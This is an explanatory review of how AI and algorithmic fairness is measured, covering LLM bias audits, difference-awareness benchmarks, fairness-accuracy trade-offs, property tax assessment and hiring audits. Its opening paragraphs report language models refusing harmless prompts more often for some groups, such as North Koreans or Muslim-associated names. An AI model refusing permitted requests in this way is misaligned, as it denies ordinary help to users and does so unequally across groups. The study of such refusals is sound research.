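The first three instruments all made North Koreans look better treated once the refusals were added back. HurtLex seems to have given the right result, but only because the program splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" happens to be on HurtLex's list of hurtful words. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97. The other three instruments were no help because the toxicity classifier flagged no refusals and two small Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind.

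A better judge would not solve the problem by itself. In 10 of the 154 cases, the Llama judge did describe the refusal itself as a harm, but it did the same for refusals of American prompts. Scoring one response at a time cannot show that one group gets more refusals than another. An audit has to count refusals by group, which is why Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting them as a separate outcome. The counting also needs care, because their first filter missed 20 refusals in which Llama's output used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and the second ratio came out at 1.15 instead of 1.76.

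This study shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. All three models were small, only one refused anything, and its refusals about North Korea may have had more to do with sanctions than with prejudice. The prompts were also designed to provoke bias, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals. But Kashif and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chehbouni and colleagues in which Llama 2 refused harmless prompts with Muslim-associated names far more often than those with white-associated names. Other researchers have argued that question-answering benchmarks can also count a refusal as evidence of fairness.

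### When groups should get different answers

A model can also get a good score by ignoring differences that matter. A shop that bans employees from wearing any headgear treats a hijab and a baseball cap identically, but US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious dress. When Wang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini in January 2025 to suggest actors who could play the last emperor of China, without relying on stereotypes, it first suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, who is white.

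Because most of the benchmarks they reviewed reward identical treatment, Wang and colleagues built eight tests of 2,000 questions each. In each test, half of the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them alike. Four tests cover facts: religion by country, who works in which occupation, US discrimination law, and which religious groups could argue for asylum. The other four require value judgements about which of two assumptions or statements is more harmful, whether a group needs extra help to enter an occupation, and when using another culture's traditions is wrong.

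Every question offers two groups and a third option meaning that there is no relevant difference. The researchers compute two scores:

DiffAware = A ÷ (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A ÷ (A + D + E)

For questions that call for a distinction, A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the wrong group, and C neither. For questions that call for equal treatment, D and E are the number of times it wrongly picks the first and second group, respectively. DiffAware measures the share of real differences the model recognises. CtxtAware falls when the model also makes distinctions where it should not. Random guessing scores about 33% on both.

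| | Model that rarely distinguishes | Model that nearly always distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Right group (A) | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong group (B) | 20 | 50 |
| Neither, wrongly (C) | 880 | 50 |
| A group, wrongly (D + E) | 20 | 900 |
| DiffAware | 10% | 90% |
| CtxtAware | 83% | 50% |

Neither of these invented models is any good, and it takes both scores to see why.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on BBQ and DiscrimEval, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 95% on those tests but rarely exceeded 75% on the new ones. More capable models, as measured by general knowledge, had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores.

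The researchers then tried four published prompts for reducing bias, one of which tells the model to answer as if it did not know anyone's protected characteristics. In three of the larger models, these prompts lowered DiffAware almost every time. Some models replaced correct answers with wrong ones. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, after the prompt, that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised DiffAware but usually lowered CtxtAware. The prompts changed how often a model distinguished between groups but did not make it more accurate about when to do so.

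Newer models have similar trouble. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tests of value judgements on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, whose DiffAware scores are in the table. For the middle column, the researchers had the model answer again after each of three follow-ups and averaged the results. Two of the follow-ups warned against bias or stereotypes, and the third only repeated the question.

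| | Direct answer | After follow-ups | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Harmful statements | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Help to enter an occupation | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

The follow-ups lowered the score in most cases, though GLM-5.1's scores rose on two of the four tests. In the two-step method, the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. Zhang and colleagues take the improvement from this method as a sign that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler.

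That explanation fits some results better than others. On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy over all 2,000 questions rose from 57% to 69%, a real improvement. On occupations, it fell from 60% to 52% as the model became more willing to favour one group, whether or not there was a reason to. In the first step, the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of cases, when it mattered in only half, and its correct answers to the 1,000 questions that called for equal treatment dropped from about 440 to 140.

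Wording also affects these scores. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score on the occupation questions ranged from 2% to 83% across 22 combinations of prompts. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise differences.

A more basic objection is that half of the suite builds in values that many people reject. On the occupation test, the right answer is to make an extra effort for a minority group whenever a job pays well and the group's share of it is less than three-quarters of its share of the workforce. Someone who knows all the relevant facts but opposes affirmative action would fail this test. The tests of harmful speech also assume that an insult is worse when it matches a stereotype, but a person could understand the stereotype and still disagree.

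Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute these values. They state the assumption behind each test, advise against averaging scores across tests, and suggest that users pick the tests they find relevant. They could add that a benchmark rewarding identical treatment also depends on value judgments, which are usually left unstated. But the objection weakens the finding about debiasing prompts, because those prompts had a much larger effect on the value questions. A model told to ignore race is following its instructions when it answers that no racial group needs extra help. The factual questions are better evidence of harm, because no view about affirmative action justifies misstating who works in an occupation.

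### What each person received

Equal opportunity compares two rates, a word list counts bad words, and a paired prompt checks whether two answers match. These scores can all improve while someone loses a loan, an answer or a religious accommodation, because none of them records what each person got. Even an accurate approval rate omits how much each person was lent. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) describes a lender that approves two similar groups at the same rate but gives one of them much less credit. If each approved applicant received $10,000 in group A and $5,000 in group B, demographic parity and equal opportunity could both hold exactly.

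Comparing groups is still worthwhile because a gap is often the first sign that something is wrong. Problems arise when the gap is the only number a developer has to improve. In the lending example, an auditor could catch the problem with just one more row showing how many approved applicants repay. That number falls from 50 to 45 in group A and stays at 30 in group B.

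## Measured trade-offs between fairness and performance

In theory, a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy a lot, a little or not at all, so researchers have to measure the loss case by case. Most have used a few public datasets that are convenient but far removed from any real decision. Better evidence comes from census surveys, public programmes and property tax records.

### Curves from the usual datasets

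A common experiment is to train the same model repeatedly, giving fairness more weight each time, and plot accuracy against fairness. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, did this with a small neural network that minimises

average prediction error − λ × fairness ratio

The ratio is calculated like the impact ratio, but with average predicted probabilities instead of selection rates. When λ is 0, fairness has no effect on the network's training. Raising λ improves the ratio but lowers accuracy.

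| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accuracy at λ = 0 | Fairness ratio at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 84.9% | 0.46–0.49 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 96.6% | 0.55–0.64 |
| German Credit | Whether an applicant is creditworthy | about 80% | 0.57–0.71 |
| MEPS, a US health survey | Ten or more medical visits in a year | 86.6% | 0.50–0.56 |

The ranges cover four versions of the ratio. On all four datasets, accuracy generally fell as fairness improved. On Adult and the health survey, accuracy hardly changed at first and then dropped more noticeably, as the theory of the frontier predicts. The German Credit curve was erratic because the dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so a few changed predictions can move the result.

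The COMPAS result seems the most encouraging, but it may not be reliable. At one setting the ratio reached 0.95 while accuracy fell only half a point, from 96.6% to 96.1%. Both accuracy figures are implausibly high for predicting what defendants will do over two years, probably because of leakage, where the inputs contain information that gives away the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) lists leakage among the problems with ProPublica's COMPAS files. The ratio also uses average probabilities, which can move closer together without changing many yes-or-no decisions.

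Fabris and colleagues surveyed more than 500 papers on algorithmic fairness and found that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were the most popular datasets, with 118, 81 and 35 uses. All three are poor guides to policy. Adult comes from a 1994 census survey, and the task is to predict whether a respondent earned more than $50,000. Hardly anyone needs that prediction, so it is unclear how losing two points of accuracy would harm anyone. The $50,000 threshold is also arbitrary, and *Retiring Adult* (2021) shows that findings about fairness change when researchers use a different one.

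COMPAS concerns a real decision, but its labels are arrests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also reports that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its files. The reoffending rates of 51% and 39% given earlier are therefore probably too high.

The German Credit dataset describes loans from 1973 to 1975 and includes only people who received one. Its original documentation was so inaccurate that it swapped the labels for German and foreign workers. The dataset uses the same code for single men and for women who are or have been married, so nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex. Researchers have still used it to test fairness between men and women.

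These datasets can show that an algorithm works as intended, but the size of a trade-off measured on them is weak evidence of what a bank or court would lose. They are still standard. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) bases all six of its tests on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset.

### Moving the cut-offs after training

How much performance a model loses when it is made fairer also depends on the method. Developers can change the training data, change the training process, or keep the finished model as it is and choose a separate cut-off for each group. The last option, called post-processing, is the simplest, and hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on it.

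Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested these claims. They left out the COMPAS and German Credit datasets because of flaws in the data and relied mainly on a 2018 US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records per task. The tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, health insurance coverage and whether someone had moved house. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning and fairness methods with 50 random settings each. They used equalised odds as the fairness standard and measured violations as the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two of four racial groups.

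They identified two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually held post-processing to exact equality but let other methods leave a small gap between groups. Suppose a new method reaches 80% accuracy with a gap of 5 points, and post-processing reaches 78% with no gap. The new method looks more accurate, but post-processing might reach 81% with the same gap. The other methods also often started from a different model, so a better result might come from better predictions rather than a better way of making them fair.

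To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each model, including those trained to be fair, and chose the cut-offs that made it most accurate. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then picked the model with the best scores and changed only its cut-offs to reach each level of fairness. In every task, this model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every level, within the margin of error.

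In three of the five tasks, the model with the best scores was trained with a fairness method. These methods can produce good predictions, but they had no advantage in trading accuracy for fairness. One of them also took about ten times as long to train.

Moving the cut-offs can still lower accuracy, but it gives developers an easy way to measure how much accuracy they must give up for fairness. If a more elaborate method seems to require a larger loss, the method may be at fault. Exact equality can cause an especially large loss, since it may require making some decisions at random in every group but one. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need for random decisions.

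Their evidence covers only tabular data and equalised odds, and they take no position on whether error rates should be equal. Setting a separate cut-off for each group also requires a decision-maker to know each person's group and use it in the decision, which the law may forbid.

### Programmes with a fixed number of places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found almost no trade-off in four settings where a programme could help only a limited number of people. Three came from projects with government agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical programme built on public data.

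| Programme | Capacity | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 people in four months | White and non-white people |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose, California | Too few inspectors to visit all 4,500 properties each year | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, San Salvador | 10,000 students | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
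| Advice for teachers raising money online, United States | 1,000 projects in two months | Schools with more and less poverty |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision and used equal opportunity as the fairness standard. In the jail programme, precision is the share of the 500 people given places who would have gone back to jail. They kept the total number of places fixed and chose how many to give each group, using past data to set the numbers and later data to test them.

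Before the adjustment, the true positive rate in the jail programme was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people. The largest disparity, in San Salvador, was about 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting.

Suppose the jail programme replaces 60 white people just above the cut-off with 60 Black people just below it. If the first group has a 45% chance of returning to jail and the second a 42% chance, the programme would reach, on average, about two fewer people who would have returned. With 500 places, that lowers precision by about 0.4 percentage points. The loss is small because everyone near the cut-off has a high risk. A programme with many more places would have to go further down the list, where fewer people need help and equalising the rates could require larger changes.

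Rodolfa and colleagues suggested this but did not establish it. When they varied the number of places in the jail programme, the adjustment barely reduced performance at any size they tried. They also expected a larger reduction where a model predicts much less well for one group.

The 60 white people in the example still lose their places, even though the loss of precision is negligible. Rates can also be equal but low for every group. If 4,000 people need help and the programme has 500 places, it can reach at most one in eight. The study measured whom each programme would have selected, but did not show whether the help benefited them.

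### Property tax

Property tax gives a more direct measure of harm, because an error in predicting a home's value changes the owner's tax bill. American local governments tax homes in proportion to their market value, which government assessors estimate. Assessments are regressive if owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax than owners of expensive ones.

Suppose a county has two houses and needs to raise $5,000, which is 1% of what they are worth.

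| | Cheap house | Expensive house |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Assessed value | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Tax owed on the true value | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Tax charged | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| Tax as a share of sale price | 1.5% | 0.875% |

The owner of the cheap house pays $500 that the other owner should have paid. One way assessors measure this is the price-related differential, which divides the average ratio of assessed value to sale price by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. Here the average is (1.5 + 0.875) ÷ 2, or about 1.19, and the ratio of the totals is 1, so the differential is about 1.19. Anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.

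Poor data and models are the main cause of regressivity today, though corruption and legal limits on assessments can also cause it. A buyer can walk through a house, while an assessor may know little more than its size and age. With so little information, estimates tend to cluster around the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones.

In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Evelyn Smith, Emma Harvey and colleagues studied 26 million single-family home sales between 2018 and 2023, covering 95% of US counties. By one of their measures, 98% of counties had regressive assessments. Counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones.

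However, more accurate assessments are not always fairer. Suppose the assessor had valued the two houses at $150,000 and $480,000, and the owner of the expensive one appealed and had its value corrected to $400,000. The average error would fall from 35% to 25%. But the county still needs $5,000, so the owner of the cheap house would pay about $1,364 instead of $1,190. This happens in practice because owners of expensive homes have more to gain from an appeal. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, owners in the top fifth by sale price appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth.

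Smith and colleagues derive an identity that shows when accuracy and fairness improve together. It uses a measure called the log coefficient, the slope of a line relating the logarithm of the assessment ratio to the logarithm of the sale price. Zero means that the ratio does not change with price, and a negative number means that assessments are regressive. If two models have the same average prediction, then

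change in log coefficient = (change in variance of predictions − change in mean squared error) ÷ (2 × variance of sale prices)

with everything measured in logarithms. A lower error helps fairness, but a lower variance hurts it, because it means that the predictions are bunching together. The table gives an example with four houses, using logarithms to base 2 so that one unit is a doubling of price.

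| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 house | $50,000 | $141,000 |
| Second $100,000 house | $200,000 | $141,000 |
| First $400,000 house | $200,000 | $283,000 |
| Second $400,000 house | $800,000 | $283,000 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance of predictions | 2 | 0.25 |
| Log coefficient | 0 | −0.5 |

Model 1 makes very large errors, but it makes them equally at both prices. Model 2 is more accurate but much more regressive. The variance of sale prices is 1, so by the identity the log coefficient changes by (−1.75 + 0.75) ÷ 2, or −0.5.

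To find out which pattern is more common, the researchers built two models for each of 2,059 counties and tested them on the most recent year of sales. One model used three characteristics of each property, such as its size and the year it was built, and the other added 1 to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In the other 1,151 counties, at least one of the two did not change significantly.

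In a second experiment, the researchers added public census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education, to a model that already used the county's existing assessments. They left out states that cap increases in assessments. Of the 1,619 counties tested, 238 had significant changes in both measures. Both measures improved in 229 of these counties, and in the other 9, one improved and the other worsened. Race was not an input, but the new data lowered assessments on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

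The identity helps explain the near-perfect record. A model fitted to past sales is usually about right, on average, among homes it values equally. When that holds exactly, the variance of its predictions rises by as much as its squared error falls, so the log coefficient must improve whenever accuracy does. The experiments were still worth running, because real models meet this condition only roughly and the experiments also used other measures of fairness. But they mostly compared one fitted model with another, and neither experiment changed anyone's tax bill.

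Cook County has used a more flexible statistical model to calculate property tax bills since 2019. An evaluation by Christopher Berry, who co-wrote the study, found that owners of the cheapest 70% of homes had saved more than a billion dollars in tax. If the county needed the same revenue, other owners had to pay more, but many of them had been paying too little.

Even in this case, the metric measures harm imperfectly. It treats the sale price as the true value, but the researchers cite evidence that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for less than comparable homes elsewhere. Exemptions can make the final bill differ from the assessment. And $500 matters more to some owners, including those with valuable homes but low incomes, than to others.

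### Requiring that no group loses

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, asked whether fairness methods can narrow gaps without making predictions worse for any group. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, uses seven image datasets, with tasks such as recognising malignant skin lesions. It compares each group's performance under a fairness method with the same group's performance under a model trained without one. This shows whether the method levels down, meaning that it narrows a gap by making predictions worse for some group.

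RandAugment was the most successful method, although it was not designed for fairness. It makes random changes to the training images to make them more varied, and it did better than the ordinary model for both groups on all seven datasets. The other 12 methods produced 83 results on the test data. Both groups did better in 22 of these and worse in 39. In 9, the disadvantaged group did better and the other group did worse, and in 13 the reverse happened.

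Many of these differences may be trivial, since the classification sets no minimum size. The ordinary model was also a demanding standard, because Tan and colleagues had already taken fairness into account when choosing it. They trained many versions and picked the one that came closest to the best result for both groups.

The metrics can diverge widely, as they do when older and younger patients are compared on one set of skin images. AUC is the probability, in percent, that the model scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. GapReg penalises differences between groups during training.

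| | Ordinary model | RandAugment | GapReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all patients | 88.4 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| AUC, worse-off age group | 84.7 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Gap in AUC between age groups | 4.1 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Equalised odds score (100 is perfect) | 86.8 | 88.4 | 98.2 |

GapReg has the smallest gap and a nearly perfect equalised odds score, but it is worse at identifying malignant lesions in both age groups. RandAugment improves the overall AUC and doesn't change performance for the worse-off group, but it widens the gap. It widened the gap in accuracy or AUC on five of the seven datasets, usually only slightly. An auditor who looked only at that gap would have rejected RandAugment, even though it was the only method that consistently avoided harm.

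Tan and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that take both images and text, and found that larger versions were more accurate on average but not consistently fairer.

### Why the results differ

The choice of starting model explains part of the disagreement. On the census data, Cruz and Hardt probably started close to the best accuracy the data allowed, so they could gain little fairness without losing accuracy. Property assessors are much further from that limit. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of their offices used statistical valuation models. A developer can also make a fairness method appear to sacrifice no accuracy by comparing it with a badly trained model, which NH-Fair tries to prevent.

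It also matters whether researchers add information or only rearrange what a model already has. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives a formula for yes-or-no outcomes when scores are calibrated for the population as a whole:

total unfairness = mean squared error × (group A's share of repayers − group A's share of defaulters)

Total unfairness is a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups in calibration and in average scores. In the earlier example with strong and weak applicants, the bank's scores of 80% and 30% have a mean squared error of 0.19. Group A makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, so the total is 0.19 × 0.2, or 0.038. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so all of this unfairness comes from unequal average scores. Repayers average 70% in group A and 50% in group B, and defaulters average 45% in group A and 33% in group B.

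If the bank found information that halved its squared error, the total would halve too. If it only adjusted its model, it could move unfairness from one form to another, and any loss of accuracy would increase the total. Several standard fairness methods showed this pattern when tested on COMPAS. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a smaller total does not always mean less harm.

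Whether fairness reduces accuracy can depend on how fairness is defined. A perfectly accurate property tax assessor would also be perfectly fair, since every owner would pay the same rate. But a bank that predicted repayment perfectly in the original lending table would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, so its impact ratio would still be 0.67. The bank could reach demographic parity only by making mistakes. Experiments that require equal predictions on the Adult dataset, where men and women have different base rates, are therefore likely to show a loss of accuracy that was avoidable in the property tax study.

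The trade-off may also depend on the share of people selected. The programme in San Salvador had places for about 3% of students, and equalising its true positive rates lowered precision by less than a point. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a clear loss in Broward County, where they assumed that judges would detain 30% of defendants. The two studies measured losses in different units and applied different fairness rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a judge who has to detain nearly a third of defendants will detain many whose risk is moderate, and in that range a parity rule can replace riskier defendants with noticeably safer ones.

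## Hiring records and the disparities that aggregate audits miss

Property tax records let researchers see how a model's errors change people's bills, but records of automated hiring are harder to get because private vendors run the software and seldom show outsiders its decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, which screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

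Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job for the employer, and trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommended those above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at the other 42%.

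### Adverse impact, position by position

The researchers counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and its selection rate was significantly lower than that of the most selected group. They measured significance with

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If there were no real difference between the groups, z would reach 1.96 in either direction only about one time in twenty. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.67 and z is 2.8, so the position shows adverse impact. If the numbers were 12 of 20 and 8 of 20, the ratio would be the same but z would be only 1.3, and the position would pass.

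When the researchers pooled all the applications, pymetrics passed. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.90. The paper reports 0.84 for Black applicants, apparently because it averages over positions, and white applicants don't have the highest rate in every position. Both figures are above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result from pooled data.

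However, federal guidelines assess each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, many positions failed.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction | Share of group's applications sent to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
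| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction is needed because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, and the last column counts only positions still flagged after it was applied. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not of all 1,746.

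The flagged positions made up a tenth of positions but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because they were popular. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by the researchers, explains how pooling can hide such gaps. Its example is a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. The following invented numbers show how this could happen.

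| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against white applicants |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

Both jobs fail the test, but the vendor's overall ratio is perfect. Other people's better chances at the warehouse don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

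In the actual data, pymetrics more likely passed because the many positions with small gaps diluted the few with large ones than because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Only 4 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants, and the pooled rates also favoured white applicants. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. Architecture and engineering was the only field where the overall ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.8.

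These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before an employer uses it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and found that the company did train them under a constraint on adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why the constraint was not enough. The people who applied for a particular job may have played the games differently from the people whose data pymetrics used to check the model.

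The size of the disparities is uncertain because only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the affected applications as a result, partly because they had to leave out positions with too little data. But the ratio for a given position could be too high or too low if people who report their race get different scores from people who don't. Many of the jobs were also outside the United States, so the study applies a US legal standard to many jobs that US law may not cover. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

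The records also contain no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Bommasani and colleagues therefore could not check whether the games predicted performance, which would matter to an employer's legal defence. Nor could they check whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory algorithm, one that served the employer as well with a smaller gap. The models learned to find people who resembled the current staff, and those people would not necessarily be good at the work.

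### People rejected everywhere

The researchers could also use the records to follow applicants across employers. They call it systemic rejection when the software fails to recommend a person for any of the positions they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of people who applied to ten.

Some people would be rejected everywhere they applied even if each decision were independent. At a rejection rate of 42%, about 3% of people would be rejected four times in a row, and about one in 6,000 would be rejected ten times in a row. The researchers calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people applied to. Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline predicted, whatever the number of applications.

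Part of the reason is that employers sometimes shared a model. The researchers found 42 models that screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant who failed at the first company would get an identical score at the second. But few people applied to two companies with the same model. More often, different models used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every pymetrics application a person made in that time.

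No comparison between groups can detect whether employers are rejecting the same people. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to two employers, and each employer rejects 50 from each group. If the employers' decisions are independent, about 25 people in each group will be rejected twice. If both employers reject the same people, 50 in each group will be rejected twice. The impact ratio is 1 at both employers in either case. People rejected twice may suffer more than people rejected once, since long unemployment can use up savings and damage health.

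It is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the shared vendor, because applicants differ in ability and ten recruiters working separately would also tend to reject some of the same people. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there closely matched the independent baseline. But Kline's team had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so differences in quality gave employers little reason to agree. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of shared software from that of real differences between applicants.

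The experiment also provides a comparison for the 4%. Of the 124 fictitious applicants with ten applications, about 3% heard back from nobody, because employers responded to only about a quarter of all applications. An applicant can therefore fail everywhere without any shared software. The pymetrics figure is also less certain because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 20 people. The 10% figure for four applications is much more reliable because it comes from more than 35,000 people.

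Bommasani and colleagues then asked whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. They ran 939 random applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so by the vendor's own standard, everyone was suitable for some positions. In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Neither number of applications is precise, because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person.

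All of these results treat a missing recommendation as a rejection. That is plausible when thousands of people apply, but the researchers could not see what recruiters did. Some employers received scores in three or five bands instead of a yes or no. In earlier work that the paper cites, recruiters with fewer applicants shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. Applicants may also have found work at employers that did not use pymetrics.

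### A public job service in Barcelona

At pymetrics, software made the first cut alone. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied a process in which software and people both narrow the field. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers in seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
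4. A commercial platform called TalentClue searches the database.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

The audit used about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, but the shortlists were less equal.

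| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work, but worse in jobs that paid more or offered full-time hours. They were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average. The gap was present within 15 of the 20 sectors, so women's tendency to work in different sectors from men did not fully explain it.

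The parity in hiring does not contradict the gaps in shortlisting, since they are measured at different stages and a gap at one stage can shrink at the next. The hiring figure is also less reliable, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect results after it sends a shortlist to an employer.

The audit could not determine what caused the gaps. TalentClue allows analysts to filter candidates by sex and age, but there is no record of whether they did. The company did not disclose how its matching works, and the data did not include candidates' skills or experience. Some of the gap would be explained if the men matched with full-time vacancies had more relevant experience, but filtering by sex would be a much more troubling explanation.

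Galdón-Clavell divided the same data by salary, sector, contract, age, education and origin, but does not report a correction for the number of comparisons. Some gaps would be expected by chance. The same person can also appear in many entries, so ordinary significance tests overstate the evidence. The mid-salary gap is probably real, since the numbers are large and the p-value is below 0.001. But that p-value is evidence against equal rates for men and women. It does not show that the true ratio is below 0.8, and the observed ratio of 0.786 is very close to that threshold. The salary figures must also leave out many entries, because men's shortlisting rate was below 10% in all three bands but 11.9% overall.

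The evidence for small groups is much weaker. Only 3.5% of non-binary candidates' entries were shortlisted, less than a third of the rate for men, but that is about 10 of 285 entries. For candidates from outside the European Union, the paper reports a group size of 242, with 0.077% reaching an employer. That would be about a fifth of one person, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, yet the data contain practically none of them. They may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed their records when preparing the data. This may be the most striking gap, but an impact ratio could not measure it because a group with no applicants has no selection rate to compare.

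The date of an audit also matters, because one done only in 2022 would have missed most of the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. That gap fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any documented attempt to reduce it. The overall shortlisting rate fell from 18% to 9% over the same period, which explains only part of why the gap narrowed.

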